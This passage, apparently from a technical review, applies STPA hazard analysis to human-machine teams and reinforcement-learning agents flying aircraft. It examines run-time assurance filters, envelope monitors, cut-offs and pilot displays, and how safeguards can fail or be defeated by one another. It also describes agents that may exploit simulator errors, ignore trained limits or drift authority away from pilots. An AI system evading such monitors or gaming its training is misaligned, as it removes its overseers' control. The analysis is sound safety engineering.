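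Kopeikin and colleagues classified 101 interactions described in the aerospace literature, some from systems in service and some from proposed systems. The proposed systems had more complex interactions than those in service. They caution that the sample doesn't represent all systems, but it suggests that the single-controller examples used to teach STPA are a poor match for what aircraft designers now want to build.

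In the second step of STPA, the analyst adds these dynamics to the control structure. Two controllers can have a horizontal link through which they communicate or observe each other. Each controller has a model of the process, its collaborators, other controllers and the environment. For the gear conflict, the analyst can ask what the copilot's model contains about the pilot's reasons. An RL policy may have no separate model of the pilot. If it trained with simulated pilots who never doubted a sensor, its behaviour towards a pilot who does is unknown, and engineers would have to test it with such pilots.

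The third step looks for unsafe combinations of control actions as well as single ones. For two controllers that can each give two commands, the first table lists the 2⁴ = 16 combinations of commands given and not given. For the landing gear, these include a gap, where neither the pilot nor the copilot gives a command, and an overlap, where the pilot gives Lower and the copilot gives Raise. A second table of eight rows covers order, such as whether one controller starts a command before the other ends a different one. As in ordinary STPA, the analyst must add the context that makes a combination hazardous.

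In the fourth step, the analyst explains how an unsafe combination could arise. The analyst first considers how the team might have come to behave this way, then looks for causes inside each controller, such as a wrong process model. The analyst then uses the nine dynamics as prompts to find causes in the collaboration, before looking for faults in the control paths, feedback and process, much as in ordinary STPA. For the opposing gear commands, the cognitive alignment prompt leads the analyst to the different views of airspeed, and the shared authority prompt leads to a design in which neither command locks out the other.

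### How fast the combinations multiply

Suppose a pilot, a copilot and a safety monitor can each give four commands. Checking each of the 12 commands for four types of UCA produces a table with 48 entries. If the analyst checks pairs of commands from different controllers, each of the three pairs of controllers has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of commands, or 48 in total. Each command in a pair can be unsafe in four ways, so each pair has 16 entries and the table has 768. At two minutes an entry, the first table takes about an hour and a half and the second takes nearly 26 hours.

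Pairwise analysis also leaves out problems that arise only when all three controllers are involved. A full table of commands given and not given would have 2¹² = 4,096 rows, even before accounting for timing.

Kopeikin manages this growth with an algorithm based on abstraction, which also automates part of the work. In a simplified version for the landing gear, the analyst groups the controllers and first asks what the crew does as a whole on final approach with the gear still up, rather than which controller gives which command.

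| The crew as a whole | Detailed combinations covered | First verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gives neither command | 1 | Unsafe |
| Gives only Lower | 3 | Safe if in time |
| Gives only Raise | 3 | Unsafe |
| Gives both commands | 9 | Potentially unsafe |

The analyst makes four judgements instead of 16, then expands the groups that need a closer look. With three controllers that share the same four commands, the analyst would judge 16 groups instead of 4,096 rows.

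Grouping controllers is safe only when it doesn't matter how many of them give a command. The pilot and copilot can both give the Lower command for the landing gear with the same result as if one of them had given it. If the command were "extend the flaps by one notch", two controllers giving it would extend the flaps by two notches, and a group called "the crew extends the flaps" would hide the problem. The analyst therefore has to understand what the commands do before deciding what to group.

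Alves and colleagues doubted that analysts could list every problematic interaction between people and intelligent machines, and wanted to link STPA to simulation. The combinations could serve as a plan for the simulations. For example, an engineer could take the row where the pilot commands Lower and the copilot commands Raise, then vary the sensor fault and the delay between the two commands. The simulator would show which delays leave the gear in the wrong position, although a human pilot's reaction to being overruled is much harder to simulate.

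### Evidence from aircraft, drones and cars

Kopeikin applied STPA-Teaming to crewed and uncrewed aircraft flying as a team, and found causal factors that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. The result is encouraging, but Kopeikin also developed the method, and a second analysis of any system has a good chance of adding to the first. As with DeepSTPA, a fairer test would give both methods the same number of hours.

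Bishop also applied the method in the thesis *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System*, which examined an early design for a laser link between aircraft. Such a link requires precise pointing and an unobstructed line of sight. The analysis found that poor coordination, as well as component failures, could cause the link to be lost. Leveson supervised both theses, so an evaluation by a group with no connection to the method would be more convincing.

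STPA-Coordination addresses the same difficulty by examining the relationship between decision-makers. It assumes that when decisions depend on one another, safety depends partly on how well the people or machines making them coordinate. *A Model-Based and System-Theoretic Approach* (Pennington, 2024) uses it to design coordination between human and AI wingmen in air combat. The journal article *Engineering safe human-autonomy teaming using STPA-coordination* (Pennington, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to teams of humans and autonomous systems.

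*Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* applied STPA to missions that had already taken place in a certification programme of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. Observers had recorded poor communication, unclear roles and mismatched intentions between operators and autonomous agents, and the analysis turned these into control structures and unsafe control actions (UCAs). The study is good evidence that coordination problems occur in practice, but it provides less evidence about whether an analyst could have predicted them, because the observations came before the analysis.

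The two extensions suit different questions. STPA-Teaming identifies opposing gear commands directly because its table has a row for that combination. When it is unclear who should watch which drone, the relationship between the controllers is a better starting point than their commands. Both extensions require a lot of work. *Safety-driven Concept Development using System Theoretic Process Analysis Extended for Coordination* (Matarazzo, 2025) derived 139 design constraints from a single relationship between a higher and a lower controller in a satellite team.

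Carmakers face a similar problem when several assistance systems share control with the driver. *Application of STPA to the integration of multiple control systems* (2014) starts from the UCAs that analysts have already found for each system and searches them for conflicts, such as one system holding the brakes while another commands the engine to accelerate. The thesis examined three driver assistance systems and found conflicts that would have prevented them from working together on the road. This method takes less work than building a full table of combinations because it reuses existing analyses, but it can miss a conflict between two commands that each look safe alone.

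This kind of search requires knowing when each system will act. If an RL policy controls the brakes, finding that out takes test runs, and retraining may change when the policy brakes.

Most of this work concerns designs or small case studies. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* (Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, 2025) considers electric vertical-takeoff aircraft in which people and machines divide tasks in new ways. It argues that assuring the safety of such teams requires relevant, reproducible research.

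### A copilot that learns when to alert the pilot

*Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a copilot system, built for air taxis, that learns from the pilot's answers. GPS can become unreliable among tall buildings, so the copilot compares positions from GPS, a laser scanner and an inertial unit, which estimates movement from acceleration and rotation. If the sensor in use disagrees with the others, the copilot can alert the pilot and recommend switching to another.

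The copilot divides the size of the disagreement into four ranges. It never alerts the pilot in the normal range and always does in the most serious one, the safety range. In the two ranges between them, levels 1 and 2, it uses RL to learn the pilot's preferences, receiving a reward when the pilot accepts an alert and a penalty when the pilot rejects it. If the pilot doesn't answer within 5 seconds, the copilot may switch to a reliable sensor by itself, as long as the error is within a "safety threshold".

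The agent runs on Soar, a software architecture that imitates human reasoning with explicit rules. RL adjusts the scores for a few choices, such as "warn" and "do not warn" for each sensor. The pilot's display shows these scores, so the policy is far easier to inspect than a neural network.

Before running the agent, the team used formal verification instead of STPA to check the communication between copilot and pilot. The engineers wrote down what each component assumes about the others and what it guarantees in return, a practice that Alves and colleagues recommend for making an analysis less subjective. A program then checked whether these guarantees were enough to meet the requirements for the whole system. To test an unresponsive pilot, the team introduced a fault in which the pilot doesn't answer an alert, and the checker returned a counterexample of two steps:

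| | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor in use | Sensor 1, unreliable | Sensor 1, unreliable |
| Size of the error | Level 1 | Level 2 |
| Reliable alternative | Available | The copilot had recommended sensor 2 |
| Pilot's answer | None | None |

This breaks two requirements. One is that the pilot responds to alerts, which fails when the pilot is silent. The other allows an unreliable sensor to stay in use only if the pilot disagreed with the alert, the sensor has just become unreliable, or no reliable sensor was available on the previous step. None of these exceptions applies at the second step. In STPA terms, the copilot does not switch sensors when the one in use is unreliable, another is available and the pilot is silent. This is a gap in authority because the copilot waits for a decision that the pilot does not make.

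The 5-second rule looks like a remedy, but the description of the checked model doesn't mention it. If "within a safety threshold" refers to the safety range, as it does elsewhere in the study, the rule wouldn't apply at the error levels in the counterexample. The team could test whether the rule works by adding it to the model and running the checker again.

The rule also treats silence as permission. A silent pilot may be unconscious, busy with another emergency, or still comparing the sensors. An air taxi flying at 50 metres per second covers 250 metres in 5 seconds, so the copilot can't wait long. But Ganeriwala and colleagues say the pilot keeps ultimate authority over final decisions, which is hard to reconcile with a switch the pilot never approved. A designer could reduce the conflict by letting the pilot reverse the switch or answer "wait".

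The learning results are difficult to interpret. A script played the pilot, with no human pilots taking part, and the study describes the script's preferences inconsistently. One table lists a preference for a GPS alert at level 1 but not at the more serious level 2, while the experimental description gives a preference for alerts from level 2 upwards. The reported scores favour level 1 alerts for the inertial unit, which disagrees with both descriptions. The study shows that the agent's scores respond to feedback, but gives weak evidence that the agent learned the pilot's preferences.

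### How learning could shift authority

The study did not measure whether learning changes who really makes the decisions. It plausibly could, because the pilot's answers help determine which decisions the pilot is asked to make later.

Suppose that the copilot keeps a score V for alerting the pilot to level 2 errors. V starts at 0, and each answer moves it a fifth of the way towards the reward, which is 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. The score for staying quiet remains at 0. After three rejections, V is −0.488. One of the selection rules that Ganeriwala and colleagues tried, the Boltzmann rule, turns scores into probabilities:

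$$P(\text{alert}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-V/T}}$$

The temperature T controls how often the agent tries the option with the lower score. At a temperature of 1, the copilot alerts the pilot to 38 per cent of these errors. At 0.1, it alerts the pilot to only 0.75 per cent, or about one in 130. The pilot may have rejected those three alerts because of a heavy workload on one flight, but at the lower temperature would seldom get a chance to correct what the agent learned from them.

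The experiment partly concealed this problem. Its script penalised every decision that differed from the pilot's preferences, so the agent could learn that it should have given an alert. A real pilot can't reject an alert that never appears. The pilot might notice the sensors disagreeing on the map and complain, but this requires the vigilance the copilot is supposed to provide.

Authority could also move towards the copilot if the pilot gets used to good recommendations and accepts every alert without checking. With the 5-second rule, the pilot could produce the same result in the safety range by doing nothing. In both cases, the control structure would still show the pilot in charge.

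Some design features limit the shift. The copilot always alerts the pilot in the safety range, whatever it has learned, and the display shows the learned preferences. A pilot who checked the display before a flight might notice that level 2 alerts had almost stopped. An analyst could make this more dependable by adding a constraint that the copilot must raise at least one in ten level 2 errors, regardless of its scores. Engineers could also sort the errors in the flight records by whether the pilot decided, the copilot decided after a silence, or the copilot never raised them. A change in these proportions would be a measurable sign that authority had shifted.

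### A monitor for pilot and copilot

The remedies above rely on the copilot following its fixed rules. Alves and colleagues also propose a separate "pervasive monitor", which checks the whole aircraft and its surroundings against models of safe flight. It checks for unsafe states, whether the pilot or the copilot caused them, and doesn't evaluate the quality of the copilot's decisions. It can therefore work without information about who had authority at the time.

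They express the risk per unit of time as:

$$\text{Risk} \le c_1 F_A P_{M1} + c_2 P_{M2}$$

Here F_A is the probability that the aircraft, including its pilot and copilot, gets into a potentially unsafe condition. P_M1 is the probability that the monitor misses it, P_M2 is the probability of a false alarm, and c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two kinds of failure. For catastrophic failures, the product of F_A and P_M1 should be around one in a billion per hour. If replacing the second pilot raised F_A to one in 100 million per hour, a monitor that missed at most one case in ten would be enough to meet that target. Alves and colleagues suggest this figure for the monitor but admit to "plucking a number from the air". They would allow about one false alarm per aircraft per year, or roughly one in 10,000 hours.

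The two demands conflict because a more cautious monitor misses less but raises more false alarms. The multiplication is also valid only if the monitor fails independently of everything else. If it used the airspeed sensor from the gear example, it could make the same mistake as the copilot at the same time. Alves and colleagues therefore want the monitor to have a different design and to be physically separate from the rest of the automation.

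A monitor that only gives warnings does not change which controller has authority. Run-time assurance (RTA) lets a separate monitor change or replace a command that would take the system outside a defined safe set of states. The monitor is then another controller, so the analyst has to consider when it takes authority and when it gives it back. If it returns control to an RL agent just inside the boundary of the safe set, the agent may head straight for the boundary again. The same questions apply to flight tests of learning agents, such as those on the XQ-58A, a large uncrewed aircraft. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) applies STPA to the XQ-58A ahead of its first flight under the control of learning agents.

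## Two analyses of aircraft flown by reinforcement-learning agents

Flight testers have to let an RL agent control a real aircraft before anyone can fully explain its policy. Hobbs and colleagues applied STPA to Have Leash, a hypothetical flight test in which an agent flies one jet into formation with another. Bowers and Thomas applied it to the XQ-58A before learning agents first flew the aircraft in July 2023. The Have Leash system had not yet been built, so Hobbs and colleagues could write requirements for its design. The XQ-58A was already finished, so Bowers and Thomas could mostly change only how it was tested.

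### The Have Leash flight test

In Have Leash, a human pilot flies the lead aircraft through planned manoeuvres. The agent flies a second aircraft, the wingman, which starts well clear of the lead. It has to bring the wingman to a set distance and angle behind the lead and hold it there. The wingman would be either a Learjet or the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. Both are crewed test aircraft that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. A test engineer on board switches the agent on for each test, and three safeguards protect the flight:

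| Safeguard | What it checks | What happens at a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Run-time assurance filter | Distance to the lead and to the edge of the test range | The filter changes the agent's command |
| Envelope monitor | The aircraft's own limits, such as airspeed, angle of attack and g-force | The monitor switches control to the safety pilot |
| Safety pilot | Distance to the lead, the edge of the range and several softer rules | The pilot takes control |

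Hobbs and colleagues add the softer rules to STPA as "soft safety constraints." One is that the wingman should stay at or below the lead's altitude when the two are within 500 feet, so that the safety pilot can keep the lead in view. Another is to stay out of the lead's jet wash, the disturbed air behind the engines. Breaking such a rule for a few seconds may do no harm, but the risk grows the longer the violation lasts. Engineers would teach the agent these rules through penalties in training, and the filter would not enforce them.

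### How the filter changes a command

The filter compares the agent's command with a set of barrier constraints and sends the aircraft the closest command that satisfies all of them. Hobbs and colleagues write this as:

$$u_{\text{act}}(x) = \arg\min_{u} \lVert u_{\text{des}} - u \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad BC_i(x,u) \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } i$$

Here x is the state of the aircraft, u_des is the command the agent wants, and u_act is the command the aircraft receives. If the agent's command already satisfies every constraint, the closest permitted command is the same one and the filter changes nothing. Each barrier constraint has two parts:

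$$BC_i(x,u) = \dot{h}_i(x,u) + \alpha(h_i(x))$$

The safety margin hᵢ is zero at the boundary of the safe set and positive inside it, and ḣᵢ is its rate of change under the command. The function α is zero at the boundary and increases with the margin, so the aircraft may approach the boundary quickly when it is far away but only slowly when it is near.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the wingman must stay 150 metres from the lead and that the agent directly chooses its closing speed. The margin is the distance minus 150, and α is a tenth of the margin per second. The constraint then limits the closing speed to a tenth of the remaining margin. If the agent always asks for 20 metres per second, the filter behaves as follows:

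| Distance to the lead | Highest permitted closing speed | Speed the filter sends |
|---|---|---|
| 650 m | 50 m/s | 20 m/s |
| 350 m | 20 m/s | 20 m/s |
| 250 m | 10 m/s | 10 m/s |
| 150 m | 0 m/s | 0 m/s |

A real aircraft can't change speed instantly. If the wingman can slow down by 2 metres per second every second, it needs 100 metres to lose a closing speed of 20 metres per second (20² / (2 × 2) = 100). At 200 metres from the lead it still has the required separation, but only 50 metres in which to stop closing. The margin must therefore account for the stopping distance as well as the current distance. Hobbs and colleagues describe this problem and require a margin that the aircraft's controls can always keep above zero.

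Engineers must also define "closest". The agent commands pitch, roll, speed and yaw, which have different units, so the definition must set how many knots of speed count as much as one degree of roll. With a poor definition, the filter could command a violent turn instead of a small reduction in speed, even though both would keep the wingman clear of the lead.

### How one safeguard can defeat another

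The safeguards share equipment. The agent's command passes through the filter to a control selector, which sends either the filtered command or the pilot's command to the aircraft. To take over, the pilot sends a request to the envelope monitor, which switches the selector. A fault in the monitor could therefore both disable the monitor's own protection and block the pilot's request. Hobbs and colleagues list this case and require the monitor to default to pilot control when it has a fault. This requirement works for faults that the equipment can detect.

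The filter can also trigger the monitor. If the wingman is about to leave the test range, the filter may command a turn tight enough to exceed the monitor's limits. The monitor then cuts off both the agent and the filter mid-turn, and the pilot has to finish it. The corresponding requirement is that the filter must function within the monitor's limits. Hobbs and colleagues do not specify how much margin to leave between the two sets of limits.

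A harder case, which the team identified before the analysis, is a pilot losing consciousness under high g-forces. If the agent's manoeuvre causes this and also exceeds the g-limit, the monitor will give control to an unconscious pilot. The paper recommends that pilots check their health before the flight and end the test early if they suspect they are impaired, but this does not help a pilot who has already passed out. The analysts could have asked who else on board can fly the aircraft and how that person would know to take over.

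### What the Have Leash analysis produced

Hobbs and colleagues identified five losses, which they call accidents, and six hazards. Four are safety hazards, such as the aircraft losing control or violating minimum separation. The other two are failing to keep the test data and failing to carry out the planned test, either of which would require another flight and put the crew at more risk. The team also used interviews with stakeholders to list 14 "common cause scenarios", such as a loss of GPS.

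The paper gives no totals for the later steps, but its tables contain 69 UCAs, 85 scenarios and 86 numbered requirements. Forty-two of the UCAs concern information that the lead sends to the wingman, including its position, fuel and voice messages. Only four concern the agent's output, and one of those is a failure to record data.

Much of the larger group would not count as UCAs under the handbook by Leveson and Thomas. Hobbs and colleagues include unsafe feedback in their definition, but under the handbook, an inaccurate position report would be a cause of the wingman's unsafe command. The total of 69 is therefore a poor measure of how thorough the analysis is. The repetitive tables also contain errors. In ten requirements, covering items from airspeed to fuel, the lead must report a bad value as an invalid "orientation rate", apparently because someone copied the text from one row to the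 next. The team describes the tables as work in progress.

The agent's main UCA is giving a command that would lead to a loss of separation, a loss of control, a departure from the permitted airspace, harm to the pilot or aircraft, or an early end to the test. The scenario lists one cause, "training that does not consider safety constraints". The requirement is to train the agent with penalties for breaking the soft rules and the monitor's limits, to use run-time assurance during training, or both. The listed cause explains little compared with the development failures an analyst can find by including the training team in the control structure.

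### One unsafe control action in detail

The analysis of the filter is more specific. One UCA is that the filter does not provide a command when the aircraft needs one to keep safe separation or stay inside the test range. Hobbs and colleagues give three scenarios:

| Why the command is missing | Requirement |
|---|---|
| The data link between the filter and the control selector drops out | The selector alerts the pilot that it has received no signal |
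| No safe command exists | The filter alerts the pilot that it has failed to find one |
| Someone turns the filter off and then on again when the aircraft is already breaking a limit | The crew's interface checks for a breach and warns them before they turn the filter back on |

The last scenario shows that STPA can find hazards in which no component has failed. The filter's mathematics may be correct, but a barrier constraint keeps an aircraft inside the safe set only if the aircraft starts there, and a crew member can violate that condition by flipping a switch.

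The requirement is too weak, however, because it only has the interface check whether the aircraft is breaking a limit. In the earlier example, the wingman at 200 metres was not yet breaking a limit but could no longer stop in time. The interface should check whether the aircraft is inside the filter's safe set, which accounts for stopping distance. Hobbs and colleagues recognised that such a check is needed at the start of each test, and the same check would work here.

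This scenario also affects the training requirement. Suppose engineers train the agent with the filter on and without penalties for unsafe commands, as the requirement allows. Whenever the agent commands the aircraft to close too quickly, the filter slows it, so the agent is never exposed to the result of its own command. It could learn to command 20 metres per second at every distance. If it does, the aircraft will fly at that commanded speed when the test engineer turns the filter off. The plan includes flights with agents trained with and without the filter, which would let the team compare them. An analyst could reduce the risk now by requiring a penalty whenever the filter intervenes during training.

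### The XQ-58A and its three layers of protection

The XQ-58A's agents chose the load factor (how hard the aircraft pulls, in g), the roll rate and the throttle. One programme had developed the aircraft and a separate one had developed the agents before the two came together. Bowers, who worked at the squadron that tested the aircraft, and Thomas describe three layers of protection:

| Layer | Protection |
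|---|---|
| Aircraft | Command limiters cut each command to a permitted range, and an automatic cut-off disables the agent if the aircraft exceeds its speed or altitude limits |
| Agent | Training in simulation teaches the agent to stay within limits, and the agent disables itself if it exceeds them |
| Test procedures | The remote pilot can disable the agent at any time and must do so if the aircraft exceeds any limit, and the team is briefed on unsafe behaviour |

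The team held three STPA sessions. The first took four days and covered the aircraft alone. The second took five days and added the agent, and the third took two days and covered the agent in more detail. The first two sessions included training in the method, so the 11-day total includes time spent learning STPA.

### Treating the agent as a black box

The team assumed that the agent "could do anything at any time" and asked whether the surrounding protections could handle every resulting situation. The agent's connections still limited it to sending three kinds of flight command, asking for control or disabling itself. The analyst can examine any sequence of these actions without knowing why a neural network would produce it.

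This differs from the usual fourth step of STPA, which Bowers and Thomas illustrate with a conventional autonomous aircraft that abandons its landing even though it is low on fuel. The aircraft's software estimates the crosswind at the runway from the aircraft's sideways motion higher up, and a programmed rule makes it abort if the estimate is too high. The remote operator has a report that the wind on the ground is acceptable, so they expect the aircraft to land and don't force it to. An engineer can trace this scenario to a specific estimate and rule. Under the black-box assumption, analysts don't need to find the equivalents of these in a policy.

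The assumption that the agent could do anything also makes its own layer of protection unreliable, because it could ignore what it learned in simulation and fail to disable itself. An analyst could still count the self-disable function as protection if it ran in separate, conventional software, but the control structure shows it as one of the agent's commands. That leaves the limiters, the automatic cut-off and the people to prevent an accident, and the team found a weakness in each.

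### The three findings

The command limiters check each command separately, without reference to earlier ones, so they can't prevent an unsafe combination of commands or a series that alternates in direction and grows larger. For example, a limit of 4 g is reasonable in level flight, but if the aircraft has rolled to 120 degrees, its lift points partly towards the ground. Pulling 4 g then accelerates it downwards at three times gravity (4 × cos 120° − 1 = −3), even though the roll and pull commands were both within limits. A limiter set at 90 degrees per second would also permit successive roll commands of 10, −20, 40 and −80 degrees per second. Bowers and Thomas recommended a mechanism that prevents unsafe manoeuvres as well as excessive commands.

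A filter like the one in Have Leash would partly meet this need, because its constraints depend on the aircraft's state as well as the command. It could reject the 4 g pull at 120 degrees of roll and permit it in level flight, but only if the engineers had included an altitude constraint. The Have Leash filter covers only separation and the edge of the test range.

The second finding was that the team could not easily change the automatic cut-off's altitude and airspeed limits, so they could test it in flight only by flying to the real limits. If the cut-off failed there, the aircraft would already be at the edge of what was safe. With an adjustable limit, a team could set a temporary floor high above the ground, fly through it and check that the cut-off took control away from the agent. Bowers and Thomas recommended adjustable limits and wanted testers to take part in the design early enough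 to ask for them.

The third was that the remote pilot's display did not show whether the agent was in control. It showed whether "autonomy mode" was on, but even then the agent had to request control and the flight computer had to agree. When the agent was no longer in control, another automatic function levelled the aircraft before returning it to the pilot. A pilot who saw an unexpected turn therefore could not tell from the display whether the agent had caused it. The pilot could still disable the agent, but might do so too late or when the agent was not the cause. This can produce the gap in authority described earlier.

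The same gap appeared on an aircraft with no learning agent. *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator*, by McCafferty and Bumgardner, examines a remotely piloted model of an Airbus A320 with a conventional guidance system. An indicator showed the operator that the system was healthy and ready to take control, but not whether it had taken control. The display problem is therefore common to automation in general, and a team could have found it without any special method for RL.

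Bowers and Thomas concluded that the three layers were "effective but imperfect". The team could compensate for some weaknesses with extra test procedures, but described these as heavy-handed. Other problems needed makeshift solutions because the design could not be changed. Bowers and Thomas recommended using STPA during design and allowing at least five days for a detailed analysis.

### How the two analyses met the obstacles

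| | Have Leash | XQ-58A |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Two levels of detail, with the filter, monitor and selector shown separately | Limiters, cut-off and flight computer shown separately |
| Authority | Rules for when the selector switches to the pilot | An unclear indication of who is in control |
| Dependence on the analyst | Stakeholder interviews and hazards from earlier analyses | Group sessions, with one of the method's developers taking part |
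| The agent | Penalties in training, then a filter | No restrictions assumed |
| Typical remedy | A design requirement | A test procedure or a recommendation for later designs |

Both analyses are good support for Alves and colleagues' argument about architecture. Each diagram shows the agent as a single box, and the useful findings came from the connections around it. If Hobbs and colleagues had drawn the filter, monitor and selector as one "safety system", they would have had no reason to notice that the pilot's request passes through the monitor. Drawing the diagram also led them to add several missing signals, including one that shows the pilot whether the selector is receiving commands.

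Authority was easier to handle than in the single-pilot cockpit because a human could always switch the agent off, so neither team had to decide when a machine should overrule a pilot. The Have Leash team still struggled to show authority by vertical position in its diagram. The wingman is at the bottom because it would take orders from the lead in normal service, yet its safety pilot has the final say on safety during the test. The ground station, the lead and the wingman can each stop the test, so the team drew them slightly offset to show that their order is not strict. The diagram doesn't specify what happens if the three disagree.

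Dependence on the analyst's judgement remains an obstacle. A group of experts probably catches more than a single analyst would, but neither team had a second group repeat its analysis to see whether the findings matched.

### What the black-box assumption leaves out

Under the black-box assumption, an agent that exceeds a limit once in a million flights is the same as one that does so every minute. McCafferty and Bumgardner see an advantage in leaving out probabilities. Their team analysed 33 control actions and found 73 UCAs. It could not dismiss any of them by saying the operator would never do that, so it had to ask when the operator might.

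This is a good argument for ignoring probability while looking for UCAs, but it doesn't help engineers decide how reliable a safeguard must be. The required reliability depends on how often the aircraft needs the safeguard, as it does for the pervasive monitor that Alves and colleagues proposed. An automatic cut-off that fails once in every 1,000 uses would fail about once in 100 flight hours if the agent exceeded a limit ten times an hour, but only about once in a million hours if the agent did so once in 1,000 hours.

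Hobbs and colleagues recognise part of this need. They want engineers to set acceptable rates for two filter errors, missing an unsafe command and correcting a safe one, but don't propose any figures. The perturbation tests described earlier could supply the rate still needed for the agent by measuring how often it requires a safeguard in simulation.

A monitor can also estimate risk during flight. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) describes one for human test pilots, who fly aggressive manoeuvres in aircraft whose behaviour is only partly known. Engineers first simulate many flights and use them to calibrate the alerts statistically, so that the pilot has time to abandon a manoeuvre before it becomes unsafe. With an RL agent, the same approach could warn the remote pilot before the automatic cut-off has to act. The calibration would depend on how closely the simulated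 flights matched the real ones.

The XQ-58A's first flight under the agents' control adds little on this point. It lasted three hours, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's announcement, *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft*. An officer said that it "proved out a multi-layer safety framework", but the announcement does not mention whether the agent reached any limit. If it did not, the flight did not test the cut-off. Even three hours without a failure would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate as high as one an hour (−ln 0.05 / 3 ≈ 1.0). The agents' millions of hours of simulated training are much better evidence of how often they misbehave, provided the simulator was accurate.

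### Run-time assurance in flight

One aim of the Have Leash project was to fly a filtering form of run-time assurance on a full-size aircraft. A related system, called Guardrails, flew on the X-62 in September 2024. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system completed all 14 of its test points over five flights. It supervised a human pilot, whom the team told to try to break the limits.

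Guardrails does not search for the closest safe command. It continuously predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees, and then mixes the pilot's command with the backup command:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,h)}$$

Here h is the smallest safety margin along the predicted manoeuvre, and β sets how sharply the system reacts as that margin shrinks. If β is 2, the backup turn gets about 2 per cent of the weight at a margin of 2 and 37 per cent at a margin of 0.5. At a margin of zero, the backup turn takes over completely. This method takes less computing than the Have Leash filter and leaves the pilot with partial control until the margin reaches zero.

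The altitude tests used an artificial floor of 18,700 feet and an artificial ceiling of 22,700 feet, so the pilot could fly at the floor repeatedly with plenty of air below. The XQ-58A's fixed cut-off had made this kind of test impossible. The aircraft stayed between the two limits throughout, though it bobbed up and down near them as control kept shifting between the pilot and the backup manoeuvre. A sharper response would have reduced the bobbing, but the team chose to leave the pilot more control.

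The load-factor results were less clear-cut. Guardrails kept the commanded load between 0.2 and 4 g by clipping values outside that range, as the XQ-58A's limiters also do. The measured load still exceeded the limits by fractions of a g because the real aircraft's response was more complex than the model's. Singletary and colleagues nevertheless report a 100 per cent success rate on the test points. An STPA analyst would want to know whether 4 g was a true safety limit or already included a margin, since only a breach of a true limit is a hazard. The team suggests setting the command limit slightly lower or using a better model.

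Its model treats the aircraft as a single point with no wind and a zero angle of attack, and the mathematical guarantee applies to that model. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, a hazard the constraints did not cover, and the team suggests adding limits on pitch and angle of attack. A filter can enforce its constraints very well and still leave the aircraft exposed to hazards they omit, so it depends on the earlier hazard analysis.

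A hostile pilot is a reasonable but incomplete substitute for an agent that could do anything, because a pilot can reverse the stick only a few times a second, while an agent can send opposite commands at every time step. The tests are therefore good evidence that run-time assurance can restrain a determined human, but weaker evidence that it can handle the rapid oscillations that worried the XQ-58A team.

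### Learning agents in flight, 2025 and 2026

Agents have also taken on more demanding tasks, usually with a pilot on board. For missile-evasion tests called Have Remy, engineers picked the agents that had done best in simulation. Pilots took off in the X-62, gave the agent control through a tablet and stood by to take over, according to SlashGear's *How The US Air Force Is Training Its Missile-Dodging AI 'Pilots'*. Choosing the best performers makes sense, but it also favours agents that exploit the simulator's errors, so their simulated scores probably overstate how well they will fly.

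In April 2026, an agent on the X-62 used a live infrared sensor to intercept another jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 such intercepts in eight flights. It doesn't give the number of attempts or how often a pilot or safeguard intervened. Even if every attempt succeeded, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent, by the calculation used earlier for the drone's 20 runs.

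A parallel test that month, Have Holidays, put an outside company's agent on the X-62 and tried out improved safety rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within user-set limits (EIN Presswire, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, 2026). Bowers and Thomas had recommended user-set limits, which would let a team test the rules at a safe altitude. The announcement doesn't explain how the rules work or say whether the agent ever tried to break them.

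The tests have also spread beyond the X-62. DARPA (2026), the US military's research agency, announced in July that an AI agent was flying one of several F-16s converted from the ordinary fleet. In November, Halldale Group's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* reported that agents trained in simulation were flying the Gripen E in long-range combat trials. The F-16's pilot can change between human and AI control with a switch. The switch shows only which one the pilot requested, so the XQ-58A's display problem would remain unless a separate signal confirmed which controller was flying the aircraft.

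These flights show that agents trained in simulation can control real fighters well enough to complete difficult tasks under supervision. For hazard analysis, the most useful figures would be how many times a filter changed an agent's command, a monitor cut the agent off or a pilot took over, along with the hours flown. Testers could record all three kinds of event with equipment like the recorder planned for Have Leash, which stores the agent's commands alongside the filter's output. Neither DARPA's nor Lockheed Martin's announcement gives these figures.

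## Measuring and reducing disagreement between analysts

STPA leaves much of the procedure to the analyst, and nobody repeated the Have Leash or XQ-58A analysis to see how much the findings depended on who did the work. Alves and colleagues worried about this most for new kinds of system. Analysts can check a conventional airliner's hazard list against decades of accident reports, but a learning copilot has no such history, so the team thought it unclear whether STPA alone would identify all of its hazards.

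### Where analysts have to choose

Suppose two engineers apply STPA separately to the delivery drone from earlier sections. They read the same documents and start from the same losses, but they still have to make several choices during the analysis. The answers in this table are invented.

| Choice | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| System boundary | The drone in flight | The drone and the team that trains it |
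| Level of detail | One box for the drone's computer | Separate boxes for the laser scanner, the policy and the motor controller |
| Contexts that count | A tree ahead, or a gust of wind | A tree that comes into view late, during a gust |
| Where causes stop | The policy turns too weakly in a crosswind | The simulator had no wind because the team built it for an indoor drone |

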